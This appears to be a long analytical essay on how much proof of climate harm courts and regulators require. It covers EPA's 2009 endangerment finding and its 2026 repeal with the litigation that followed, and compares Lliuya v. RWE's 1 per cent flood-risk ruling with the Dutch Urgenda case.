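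The forecasts of harm were less certain. EPA relied on the IPCC's projection that the planet would warm 1.8 to 4°C by 2100, with a wider uncertainty range of 1.1 to 6.4°C. It expected more heatwaves, ground-level ozone and some kinds of extreme weather. It could not say whether extra heat deaths in the United States would outnumber the deaths avoided in milder winters, and it accepted that farming and forestry might benefit for a time. Jackson judged that the evidence as a whole still pointed to danger.

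EPA also left out people's ability to adapt, arguing that nobody could predict it well. Ignoring adaptations such as future sea walls makes the expected damage too high. This matters a great deal for estimating the size of the harm but less for deciding whether there is a danger, since people build sea walls only because flooding is a danger.

On the second question, EPA calculated that US vehicles produced 4.3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. It acknowledged that it would usually expect a larger share from a source of local pollution. But climate change has so many sources that a strict minimum share would exempt all of them, and EPA reasoned that everyone who contributed "must do their part".

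### The complaint about uncertainty in 2012

Several states and industry groups challenged the finding, arguing that the science was too uncertain. The D.C. Circuit upheld it unanimously in 2012, in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA*. The judges replied that some uncertainty was not enough to overturn a finding under a precautionary law, and that waiting for certainty would often mean acting only after the damage was done. EPA had relied on the physics of greenhouse gases, records of past climate and computer models, and the court called this combined evidence substantial.

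The challengers also complained that EPA had handed its judgement over to the IPCC and similar bodies. The court dismissed this as a semantic trick. It said that EPA had reviewed and used published research, as scientists normally do, and did not have to prove again that atoms exist each time it faced a scientific question.

The challengers' best complaint was that EPA had never stated how much risk counted as endangerment. The judges said that EPA did not have to put a number on a sliding scale. This is a reasonable reading of the Ethyl ruling, since a single minimum probability would make no sense for harms of different severity. But EPA could have given a rough threshold for each kind of harm. Without one, a critic cannot tell what evidence would have led Jackson to the opposite conclusion.

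### The Energy Department's report of 2025

In July 2025 EPA proposed to rescind the finding. One of its proposed reasons was scientific and drew on a new report for the Department of Energy by the Climate Working Group, whose five members were John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All five had often criticised mainstream climate assessments.

In a July 2025 report, the US Department of Energy's Climate Working Group accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. The group argued that the warming might do less economic damage than people commonly believe, that very aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good, and that US policy would have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate. More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded in September with a review of over 400 pages. They accused the group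 of citing research selectively and misrepresenting some of it.

| Subject | The working group's claim | Its critics' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | US records show no long-term increase in most kinds, including hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts | Rare events vary too much for short records to settle the question, and the trend in heavy rain is clearer |
| Heat | The worst US heatwaves were in the 1930s | Drought and poor farming made that decade unusually hot in one region |
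| Climate models | Many models warm too quickly | The IPCC had already allowed for this in 2021, and past projections of global temperature have been fairly accurate |
| Plants | Extra carbon dioxide makes them grow faster | It does, but heat and drought can cancel the benefit |
| Sea level | US tide gauges as a group show no obvious acceleration | Satellites show that the global rise is accelerating |

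The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published their own assessment the same month. They concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence behind it had since strengthened. They called the evidence that greenhouse gases harm health and welfare, now and in the future, "beyond scientific dispute".

The working group's members defended their report by saying they meant it to draw attention to evidence that the official assessments played down, not to be a complete assessment itself. The Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, had promised not to interfere with the contents. The members noted that the IPCC itself has low confidence in many of the extreme weather trends that politicians and journalists take for granted. They thought policymakers who hear only about the damage from carbon dioxide can't weigh it against the benefits of cheap energy and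 faster plant growth. They had asked for public comments and considered open argument healthier than an appeal to consensus.

The working group's point about extreme weather is a fair correction to much political rhetoric, but it is weak evidence against endangerment. A trend that nobody has detected in a short, noisy record may still exist, and the legal standard covers harm that people can reasonably anticipate, including harm that has not yet happened. The group's economic claim does not rule out endangerment either, because warming could be less damaging than most people believe and still be dangerous.

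An agency that has to judge all the evidence can't rely on a report designed to give one side, though such a report can be useful in a debate. The National Academies' phrase describes the evidence that harm exists, but it doesn't establish how large the harm will be or whether any particular regulation is worth its cost.

Two environmental groups sued over how the department had set up the working group. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, a federal court declared in January 2026 that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, open records and a fair balance of views. The court ruled on procedure and did not decide whether the report's claims were true.

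### The repeal of February 2026

EPA received about 572,000 written comments on its proposal, and the largest share concerned the science. It then dropped the scientific argument. In EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the final rule, the Administrator, Lee Zeldin, "continues to harbor concerns" about the science of 2009 but makes no new finding. EPA instead gives three main reasons, and says that each would be enough alone:

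- Section 202(a) covers only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure, as smog does when people breathe it.
- Congress must clearly authorise an agency to decide questions of great economic and political importance, and it never did so here. Lawyers call this the major questions doctrine.
- The standards are futile, because US vehicles have too small an effect on the climate.

The rule also repealed every greenhouse gas standard for cars and lorries from the 2012 model year onward. EPA estimates the savings at over $1.3 trillion.

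Much of this dispute is about wording. The Act's definition of "welfare" includes effects on "weather" and "climate", but EPA cites dictionaries of the period that define "climate" as the usual weather of a particular region. Kranz and colleagues reply that the phrase "local or regional exposure" does not appear in section 202, and that in 2007 the Supreme Court rejected EPA's argument that the Act did not cover global climate change. EPA answers that the Court decided only what counts as an "air pollutant", not what counts as "air pollution", and that the Court's later rulings have narrowed agencies' powers.

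EPA comes closer to demanding proof when it discusses causation. It describes the links between vehicles and climate harm as "too uncertain, conjectural, remote, and convoluted" to satisfy the Act. In the same passage, though, it accepts that Congress allowed it to regulate harm that has not begun and may never happen. It reconciles the two by saying that the Act is flexible about how certain the harm must be, but not about how long the chain of causes can be. On this reading, "reasonably be anticipated" means roughly what "reasonably foreseeable" means in an injury case. The committee that proposed the phrase in 1977 had said it was meant to endorse the Ethyl ruling.

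"Remote" and "convoluted" can describe a legal limit on how far responsibility extends, but "uncertain" and "conjectural" describe the evidence. EPA says elsewhere in the rule that it has no authority to resolve the scientific disputes, yet it also makes the scientific claim that rising concentrations have harmed Americans less than the 2009 finding anticipated. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* argues that EPA is still disputing climate science but presents its objections as statutory to avoid having to support them with evidence. That criticism is justified for "uncertain" and "conjectural".

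A long chain of causes can still be well established. Vehicles emit carbon dioxide, it accumulates in the air, the planet warms, heatwaves become hotter, and more people die. If each of these five links is 99 per cent certain given the ones before it, the whole chain is 95 per cent certain, but at 80 per cent per link it is only 33 per cent certain. Anyone who calls the chain conjectural has to say which link is weak. EPA already regulates pollutants that do harm in several steps, such as nitrogen oxides, which react in sunlight to form ozone that damages people's lungs.

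### Three different demands

The dispute is easier to follow if one separates three things that a critic might want proved.

| What must be shown | EPA in 2009 | EPA in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases do harm | Yes, on the evidence as a whole | No new finding |
| US vehicles are a cause of that harm | Yes, with 4.3 per cent of global emissions | No, because the link is too remote and the effect too small |
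| Regulating vehicles would help | Not part of the finding | No, because the benefit would be trivial |

The working group's report and the National Academies' reply mainly addressed the first demand. EPA's final rule relies on the other two, so the agency could dismiss the Academies' findings on harm from greenhouse gases as "not pertinent" without saying they were wrong.

In 2009 EPA asked separately whether all the greenhouse gases in the air were dangerous and whether US vehicles added to them. EPA now says it should have asked only whether the emissions from new US vehicles themselves cause the danger. Almost no single source of carbon dioxide could meet that test. In a 2021 case, the D.C. Circuit observed that if even power plants did not contribute significantly, it would be "nigh impossible" for any source to do so.

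The third demand, for proof that regulation would help, is reasonable for any policy, but there is a dispute over when EPA should have to meet it. The D.C. Circuit held in 2012 that section 202(a)(1) requires EPA to answer only the first two questions, and that EPA considers cost and technology later, when it designs the standards. EPA now argues that the finding and the standards should be considered together. It cites *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 ruling in which the Supreme Court required it to consider costs before regulating mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. Kranz and colleagues reply that the clause in that case allowed regulation only if it was "appropriate and necessary", a much broader test than the one for vehicles.

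The order matters because a finding of danger is useful even when the first proposed remedy is bad. If EPA had to show that a particular standard was worthwhile before calling the pollution dangerous, a poorly designed standard would count as evidence that the pollution was safe.

### Whether each source is too small to matter

For the third demand, EPA used climate models to estimate what would happen if every vehicle in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases. It then halved the results to represent the standards it was repealing.

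| Effect by 2100 | No emissions from any US vehicle | Emissions halved |
|---|---|---|
| Warming avoided | 0.037°C | 0.019°C |
| Sea-level rise avoided | 1.4 cm | 0.7 cm |

EPA calls these effects negligible. The smaller ones are no more than 1 per cent of the projected change, and courts have let agencies ignore amounts of about that size. EPA also compares the 0.037°C with the variation in measured global temperature between 2016 and 2025, which was 0.14°C.

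EPA's rule calls the causal links conjectural but relies on climate model results given to the third decimal place. EPA says it is assuming the models are valid for the sake of argument. It may legitimately show that its opponents' own method leads to an awkward result, so the figures deserve an answer.

The comparison with natural variation is a poor one because it measures whether people could detect the effect, not how much good it would do. About three million people die in the United States each year, and the total varies by tens of thousands from year to year. A safety rule could save a thousand lives a year without visibly changing that total. Similarly, a reduction of 0.037°C would lower the average temperature in both hot and cool years.

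Calling a small share of the problem negligible causes a different difficulty, because small shares add up. Suppose 54 sources each cause 0.037°C of warming, for a total of 2°C. An agency that judged them one at a time would find each too small to regulate, and all the warming would still occur. Whether a share looks negligible also depends on how finely the agency divides the sources. All US vehicles produced 4.3 per cent of global emissions in EPA's 2009 figures. If one year's new vehicles are a fifteenth of the fleet, their share is about 0.3 per cent, and the share of any single model is smaller still. A German court has had to consider whether one company's small share of emissions could make it liable.

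If damage rises faster than warming, a small source also does more harm when there are other sources. In the earlier example, damage equals the square of the warming, so 2°C does 4 units of damage. Removing one of the 54 sources prevents 0.147 units, or 3.7 per cent of the total, although that source caused less than 2 per cent of the warming. If it were the only source, it would do about 0.0014 units of damage, roughly a hundredth as much. The other polluters are therefore a reason to take each one more seriously.

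In 2007, the Supreme Court rejected EPA's argument that Massachusetts had nothing to gain from a lawsuit because regulating US vehicles would not solve climate change. The Court called the emissions from US vehicles "a meaningful contribution" by any standard, and said that agencies usually "whittle away" at massive problems over time. It was deciding whether the state had a right to sue, which gives EPA some room to argue that these remarks do not apply to the endangerment finding.

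EPA has two better arguments. The first is that without a minimum contribution, nothing limits what the agency must regulate. Vehicles also emit water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, so the reasoning of 2009 might oblige EPA to regulate it too. The example is weak, because water vapour leaves the air within days and does not build up as carbon dioxide does. But the argument still holds, since some contributions are too small to matter and EPA never said in 2009 where the minimum lay.

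EPA's other argument is that even a real benefit may not be worth its cost, here $1.3 trillion. Whether this one is depends on the value of avoiding 0.019°C of warming. Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, 2°C of warming would cost it 2 per cent of that, and damage again rises with the square of warming. Avoiding 0.019°C would then save about $38 billion a year. If the United States bore a quarter of the damage, it would save about $9 billion a year.

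These damage figures are invented, and most of the benefit would arrive late in the century, so discounting makes it worth much less today. The standards might well fail such a comparison, especially if the United States counts only its own gains and other countries don't respond by cutting their emissions. They might pass if other countries do respond, or if the worst outcomes matter as much as Weitzman thought. The small size of the 0.019 figure doesn't settle the matter. Kranz and colleagues criticize EPA for calling the emissions insignificant without fully assessing the costs and benefits of regulating them. EPA published an analysis of the rule's economic effects but states that it did not rely on that analysis for any part of the decision.

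### The litigation in late 2026

Health groups, environmental groups and 18 young people challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit on 18 February 2026, the day it was published. A trade association for electric transport filed a challenge two days later, and 24 states and about a dozen cities and counties did so in March. The repeal took effect on 20 April.

The case has moved slowly. In *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, Francis Menton (2026), a blogger who supports the repeal, reports that in April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but none for the main written arguments. He suspects that the court is stalling, which could allow a new president to reverse the repeal in 2029. In May some challengers asked the court to suspend the repeal while the case continued, which would have restored the finding immediately. Menton thinks their real aim was probably to gain a few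 months.

The main preliminary dispute is about EPA's temperature figures. In April the challengers asked EPA to reconsider because it had produced new modelling after the public comment period closed. Environmental and health groups took the complaint about EPA's procedures to court in June (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). On 29 July many of the challengers asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the main case for 30 days. Their motion describes the analysis as "built on previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs" (quoted in Menton, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*). Menton considers the objection trivial, but the modelling matters because EPA offers futility as a sufficient reason for repealing the standards. Outside experts had no chance to check the final numbers beforehand.

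By mid-August the court had not ruled on the motions or scheduled the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog critical of climate policy. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the case was still pending on 19 November.

The court's reasoning will matter as much as the result. If the judges agree that section 202(a) does not cover global pollution, no future administration could use it to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, however strong the evidence became, unless Congress changed the law. If they accept only the futility argument, EPA could repeal the standards without denying that the gases are dangerous. If they reject all three arguments, EPA could return to the scientific one, which it says it is not adopting "at this time". The courts would then have to decide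 whether the working group's doubts were enough to justify a departure from EPA's 2009 judgement.

A victory for EPA could also expose companies to other claims. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program notes that if the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases, people may find it easier to sue polluters under state law. In a separate case, the US Supreme Court is considering whether federal law bars Colorado communities from seeking compensation for climate damage under state law.

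## Lliuya v. RWE and Urgenda: how much risk a court requires

People who sue a polluter or a government over climate change must show that the danger is serious enough for a judge to act on. In 2025 a German court dismissed a Peruvian homeowner's claim against an energy company because the chance of a flood reaching his house was only 1 per cent in 30 years. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court had ordered the Dutch government to cut emissions faster, although much of the expected harm was decades away.

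### The homeowner's claim

Saúl Luciano Lliuya is a farmer and mountain guide who co-owns a house in Huaraz, an Andean city below the glacial lake Palcacocha. In 1941 the lake broke through the ridge of glacial debris holding it back. The flood destroyed large parts of the city and killed several thousand people. The lake held just under 4 million cubic metres of water in 2003 and more than 17 million by 2009. The authorities siphoned some of it off, but by February 2016 the lake had filled again.

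In November 2015 Lliuya sued RWE, whose subsidiaries burn large amounts of coal. He argued that the company's emissions had helped to melt the glacier, and asked it to pay a share of the cost of flood defences equal to its share of the world's industrial carbon dioxide emissions. He first put that share at 0.47 per cent and later at 0.38. The law firm Baker McKenzie puts the full cost of the defences at about €3.5 million and the claim against RWE at €17,000.

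A court in Essen dismissed the case in 2016. The regional appeal court in Hamm revived it the following year, and its judges visited Huaraz in 2022 to gather evidence.

### The German rule on threatened harm

Section 1004 of the German Civil Code lets owners demand that someone stop interfering with their property. Courts have extended it to serious threats of future interference. Owners who pay for protection can reclaim the cost from whoever is responsible for the threat.

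The Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025) explained in its judgment of 28 May that the danger must be concrete, meaning probable enough and close enough in time. The more important the threatened interest, the lower the probability required, so a threat to life can be less probable than a threat to a garden wall and still count. US judges applied a similar sliding scale to lead in petrol.

The judges assessed the flood risk over the next 30 years. They thought nobody could make a serious forecast beyond that, because floods, an earthquake and new dams had changed the lake drastically every few decades. They rejected a shorter period because a flood might destroy the house.

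Lliuya wanted the judges to use the hundred-year flood, the benchmark for marking out flood zones in Germany. They refused, reasoning that public authorities have a general duty to guard against floods, whereas a private company should pay only for a specific threat to a specific owner.

### How the court's experts reached 1 per cent

The court appointed Rolf Katzenbach, a specialist in the stability of soil and rock, and Johannes Hübl, a specialist in Alpine hazards. They estimated the risk in four steps.

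1. They surveyed the valley with drones, built a three-dimensional model of it and examined the blocks of ice that Peruvian agencies thought might fall into the lake.
2. They calculated the smallest fall that would flood the house. At least 1.4 million cubic metres of ice would have to hit the lake and raise a wave at least 20 metres high, sending 700,000 cubic metres of water over the dams.
3. They fitted a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for extreme events, to five recorded falls between 2003 and 2024. Extending the curve to a 20-metre wave gave a frequency of about once in 3,000 years.
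4. They converted this into a probability for 30 years:

   1 − (1 − 1/3,000)³⁰ = 1 per cent

They expected the water at the house to be no more than 20 centimetres deep, too shallow to weaken the building.

The third step is the weakest, because five events in about two decades are weak evidence of what happens once in 3,000 years. The experts made several assumptions that favoured Lliuya. For example, they treated the whole barrier as being as low as its lowest dam, although it is 4 metres higher on average. Such assumptions exaggerate the flood that a given fall of ice would cause, but they don't make the estimate of how often large falls happen more reliable.

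### The claimant's higher figures

Lliuya's experts focused on rockfalls. Permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year, helps hold steep slopes together, so thawing can make them less stable. The court's experts had left large rockfalls out of their calculation because they considered the granite-like rock above the lake too strong and found no sign of one in the previous 83 years.

Wilfried Haeberli, one of Lliuya's experts, began with the frequency of large rockfalls in the Alps. He adjusted it for the smaller area of glaciers in Peru and applied it to 10 square kilometres of slopes around the lake, which gave one large fall every 250 years. He then multiplied the frequency by two to four to allow for warming. This gave a 21 to 38 per cent chance of a large fall in 30 years, or about 30 per cent.

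The Canadian firm BGC Engineering started from records of rockfalls in the surrounding national park, which implied a 0.05 per cent chance in 30 years. It multiplied the frequency by ten for local conditions and by ten again for thawing permafrost, and arrived at 4.7 per cent.

| Estimate | What would happen | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Court's experts | Water reaches the house | 1% |
| BGC Engineering | More than 1 million cubic metres of rock falls | 4.7% |
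| Haeberli's method, with the court's experts' corrections | At least 1 million cubic metres of rock, or rock and ice, falls | 5.6% |
| Haeberli | More than 1 million cubic metres of rock, or rock and ice, falls | About 30% |

Only the first row gives the chance of a flood at the house. To cause one, a rockfall would still have to hit the lake, raise a large enough wave and send enough water 25 kilometres down the valley. Haeberli estimated the chance of a destructive flood at the house at 1 to 10 per cent a year, but neither the judges nor their experts could work out how he had derived that range. Baker McKenzie reports that Lliuya's side put the chance of a flood wave at 10 or even 20 per cent once thawing permafrost was included.

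### Why the judges preferred the lower figure

The judges wanted evidence about Lake Palcacocha itself. They agreed with the court's experts that Haeberli had compared different mountain ranges without studying the rock there, and that BGC had no sound basis for multiplying by 100. BGC's own satellite measurements showed no current sign of a large rockfall. The judges also refused to multiply the 1 per cent by a "climate factor" of two to four, and added that a result below 5 per cent would still be too low.

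Verfassungsblog's *Success Without Victory* (2025) criticises the exclusion of rockfalls and the projection of past frequencies into a warmer future. The IPCC expects melting permafrost to make large rockfalls more likely in high mountains. The court's experts replied that they had allowed for warming by assuming that ice blocks stable today would break off. This answers only part of the criticism, because the calculated frequency still came from past events.

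The missing permafrost data show how the burden of proof affected the case. The experts had planned to drill into the slopes, but the Peruvian authorities did not give permission and the work was expensive. Even with drilling, they would have lacked measurements over many years. As a result, nobody could establish how much permafrost there was or whether it was thawing. Because Lliuya had to prove the danger, the judges would not assume that thawing had increased it.

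This was a reasonable way to apply the rule, but it does not show that the extra risk is zero. The 1 per cent estimate leaves out a poorly understood danger, much as the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range did.

### What 1 per cent in 30 years means

A chance of 1 per cent in 30 years is about 1 in 3,000 a year. A hundred-year flood is far more likely, with a 1 per cent chance in any one year.

| Average frequency | Chance in 30 years | How it came up in the case |
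|---|---|---|
| Once in 45 years | 49% | The court's experts first took "sufficient probability" to mean about this |
| Once in 100 years | 26% | The benchmark for German flood zones |
| Once in 300 years | 9.5% | The benchmark that Lliuya's own experts proposed |
| Once in 3,000 years | 1% | The court's experts' estimate for the house |

Given the 1 per cent estimate, Lliuya would have lost under any of these benchmarks, including the one his own experts proposed. The result therefore depended more on the evidence than on the strictness of the legal test. If Haeberli's 30 per cent estimate was right and one rockfall in three would have flooded the house, the risk would have been 10 per cent, just enough to meet the benchmark proposed by Lliuya's experts.

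The judges said that a probability of 1 per cent was too low, as was anything below 5 per cent on these facts, but they didn't say what probability would have been enough. A future claimant facing a risk of 8 or 15 per cent can't tell from the judgment whether the claim would succeed.

### One house and a whole city

The defences Lliuya wanted would have lowered the lake and protected everyone else in Huaraz too. The action threshold, the probability above which prevention costs less on average than doing nothing, can be very different for one house and for a city.

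Suppose a flood would cost each of 10,000 households €40,000, a total of €400 million, and that lowering the lake for €3.5 million would prevent all of it. The city should lower the lake if the probability of a flood is above 3.5/400, or about 0.9 per cent, so a 1 per cent risk is enough. But a single household that had to pay for the whole project should never do it, because it would spend €3.5 million to save at most €40,000.

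The damage figures are invented, but the risk to the city is probably at least as high as the risk to Lliuya's house. *Haftung für globale Emissionen?* (2025), a briefing from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), notes that the house stands a few metres above the city, outside the danger zone. A flood that killed people would be far worse than one that only damaged buildings.

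However, the lake also supplies drinking water, so acting on a false alarm could reduce that supply as well as waste €3.5 million. Peruvian officials who met the court in 2022 agreed that the existing siphons could permanently lower the lake by at least four metres, but said they held back to protect the water supply. A German court deciding between one homeowner and one company can't weigh a flood against a water shortage, as a city government can.

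Lliuya's side pointed out that Germany's highest civil court had once held a drinks company liable even though the chance of a bottle exploding was below 0.1 per cent. The Hamm judges replied that a company which keeps selling bottles will eventually injure somebody. The distinction is real, since selling a million bottles makes an injury almost certain, while the chance of a flood stays at 1 per cent however many people live below the lake. But a flood would strike thousands of people at once, and a court that considers each house separately gives no weight to that.

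The judges had good reason to be strict about a single house. If a 1 per cent risk of shallow water were enough, owners could sue over a great many remote dangers. Their test is less suitable for deciding whether anyone should protect Huaraz, because thousands of residents could each fail it even if lowering the lake were clearly worthwhile for all of them together.

### What the court accepted and what it left open

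The judges could have stopped once they had found the risk too small. They instead explained at length why a large emitter could be liable under section 1004 if a claimant proved the facts:

- **Distance is no defence.** The rule does not require the owner to live near the source of the harm.
- **RWE could have foreseen the harm since the mid-1960s.** Charles Keeling and others had by then published evidence that carbon dioxide was building up in the air, and an energy company should have followed the science.
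- **A share of 0.38 per cent is large enough.** The judges compared RWE with other emitters, none of which had caused more than 3.6 per cent of emissions, and not with the world total.
- **Permits are no defence.** An activity can be legal and still oblige a company to deal with the harm it causes to others.

EPA's 2026 argument about US vehicles has the problem that every source looks negligible beside the total. The Hamm judges' comparison avoids this problem but still excludes very small emitters. According to Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025), the judges put an average German's contribution at 0.0000000628 per cent, far too little for liability.

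Lliuya's claim also avoided the doubling rule, under which a claimant recovers nothing without showing that the defendant's conduct at least doubled the risk. A company with 0.38 per cent of emissions could not have doubled the risk of a flood in Huaraz, but Lliuya asked RWE to pay only that share of the cost of preventing one.

For this part of their reasoning, the judges assumed that Lliuya's account of the facts was true. They never decided whether human-caused warming had enlarged the lake, or how much of that RWE had caused, so the case did not test attribution science. They also left open whether to subtract the risk that would exist without climate change, for example from an earthquake, which would have put the climate-related risk below 1 per cent.

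RWE (2025) said campaigners had failed to create a precedent, while Germanwatch, which supported Lliuya, called the judgment a legal precedent with far-reaching implications in *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025). Both overstate their case. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) notes that the remarks on liability are not binding, because the judges didn't need them to reach their decision. But the remarks are the most detailed treatment of the question by a German appeal court, and any judge who disagrees will have to explain why.

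### Urgenda and the "real and immediate" risk

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the government for cutting emissions too slowly. It won in 2015 and again on appeal in 2018. In December 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

The judges relied on Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect the right to life and the right to private and family life. Under these articles, a state must take suitable measures when it knows of a "real and immediate risk" to people's lives or welfare. The judges held that this duty covers dangers to a whole population, even long-term ones. They also required prevention when it is uncertain whether the danger will materialise (Strasbourg Observers legal blog, 2020).

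The Dutch courts in Urgenda did not calculate the probability of harm, and did not need to, because the government agreed that dangerous climate change was a genuine threat. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much proof a court would require if the defendant disputed the science.

The dispute in Urgenda was about how fast the Netherlands should cut its emissions. In 2007 the IPCC published a scenario in which developed countries cut their emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020, to give a reasonable chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The Netherlands had aimed for 30 per cent until 2011, then lowered its target to 20 per cent as part of a European Union plan and intended to catch up after 2020.

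The judges in Urgenda said that the government had to show why this delay was safe, because it was widely agreed that waiting would make later cuts more expensive and increase the risk of abrupt change. The government had not done so, and this counted against it as the party that wanted to wait, whereas in Lliuya's case a gap in the evidence counted against the person who feared the harm.

The 25 per cent figure depended on policy and legal judgements as well as science. The target in the IPCC's scenario was 450 parts per million of greenhouse gases in the air. In its next report, the IPCC rated that level "likely" to keep warming below 2°C, meaning a chance of at least 66 per cent. Somebody had to decide that the remaining risk was acceptable and how to divide the cuts among countries. The judges relied on repeated statements at UN climate conferences as well as on the IPCC. But those statements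 concerned developed countries as a group, so applying the minimum to the Netherlands alone required a further legal judgement.

If the risk had turned out to be a false alarm, the order would have imposed only a limited burden, because by 2018 the government already expected to cut emissions by about 23 per cent, with a range of 19 to 27, and the order required little more than that central forecast. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* lists the order as implemented.

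### Why the outcomes differed

| | Lliuya v. RWE | Urgenda |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | A company | A national government |
| Duty | Not to interfere with another person's property | To protect residents' lives and private and family life |
| Who was at risk | The owners and occupants of one house | The Dutch population |
| How far ahead the judges looked | 30 years | Several decades |
| Main evidence | Surveys and models of one lake | IPCC reports, international agreements and facts both sides accepted |
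| Remedy sought | A share of the cost of flood defences | Faster emission cuts |

The IPCC's reports suited Urgenda's claim because the danger was global and the remedy was a national emissions target. They were less useful to Lliuya because a finding that rockfalls will become more common in high mountains doesn't show whether one will hit this lake or whether the water will reach his house.

The courts' different time horizons are also defensible. Dams and siphons can greatly change the risk from a single lake within a few years, whereas the effect of emissions on the global climate is more predictable over decades. The Dutch judges noted that the full warming from today's emissions appears only after another 30 to 40 years. A 30-year limit would have excluded much of the harm that Urgenda wanted to prevent.

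The two rulings are compatible. The Hamm judges distinguished a company's duty to one property owner from a public authority's duty to guard against floods. A suit against a government over the danger to all of Huaraz would be closer to Urgenda's, although a court would still have to consider the city's need for drinking water.

### Later claims

The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2025 is closer to Urgenda than to Lliuya because it holds that states can breach their duty to prevent climate harm before any damage occurs. Claims against companies still face the questions the Hamm judges raised.

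Two German appeal courts, in Munich and Stuttgart, had already rejected climate claims because the companies had broken no law. The Hamm judges expressly disagreed with them but did not allow an appeal to Germany's highest civil court, which might have settled the matter. Greenpeace's *Am Oberlandesgericht Hamm* (November 2025) discussed what the RWE judgment could mean for a farmer's case against Volkswagen before the Hamm court. The Volkswagen case is harder in one respect, because most of a carmaker's emissions come from vehicles its customers drive, while RWE controlled the subsidiaries that ran its power stations.

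In Switzerland, four residents of the Indonesian island of Pari sued the cement company Holcim over flooding from rising seas. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains that the residents attribute 0.42 per cent of emissions to Holcim and want it to cut its emissions, help pay for protection and compensate them for damage. Coastal flooding may be easier to prove than a lake outburst because it happens often enough to measure changes in its frequency.

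Lliuya's lawyer has also said she might represent one of his neighbours. Verfassungsblog suggests that the same experts could have found a much higher risk for a house nearer the river. The owner of such a house might show a serious danger even without allowing for thawing permafrost, but would then have to prove that RWE's emissions had contributed to it, a question Lliuya's case never reached.
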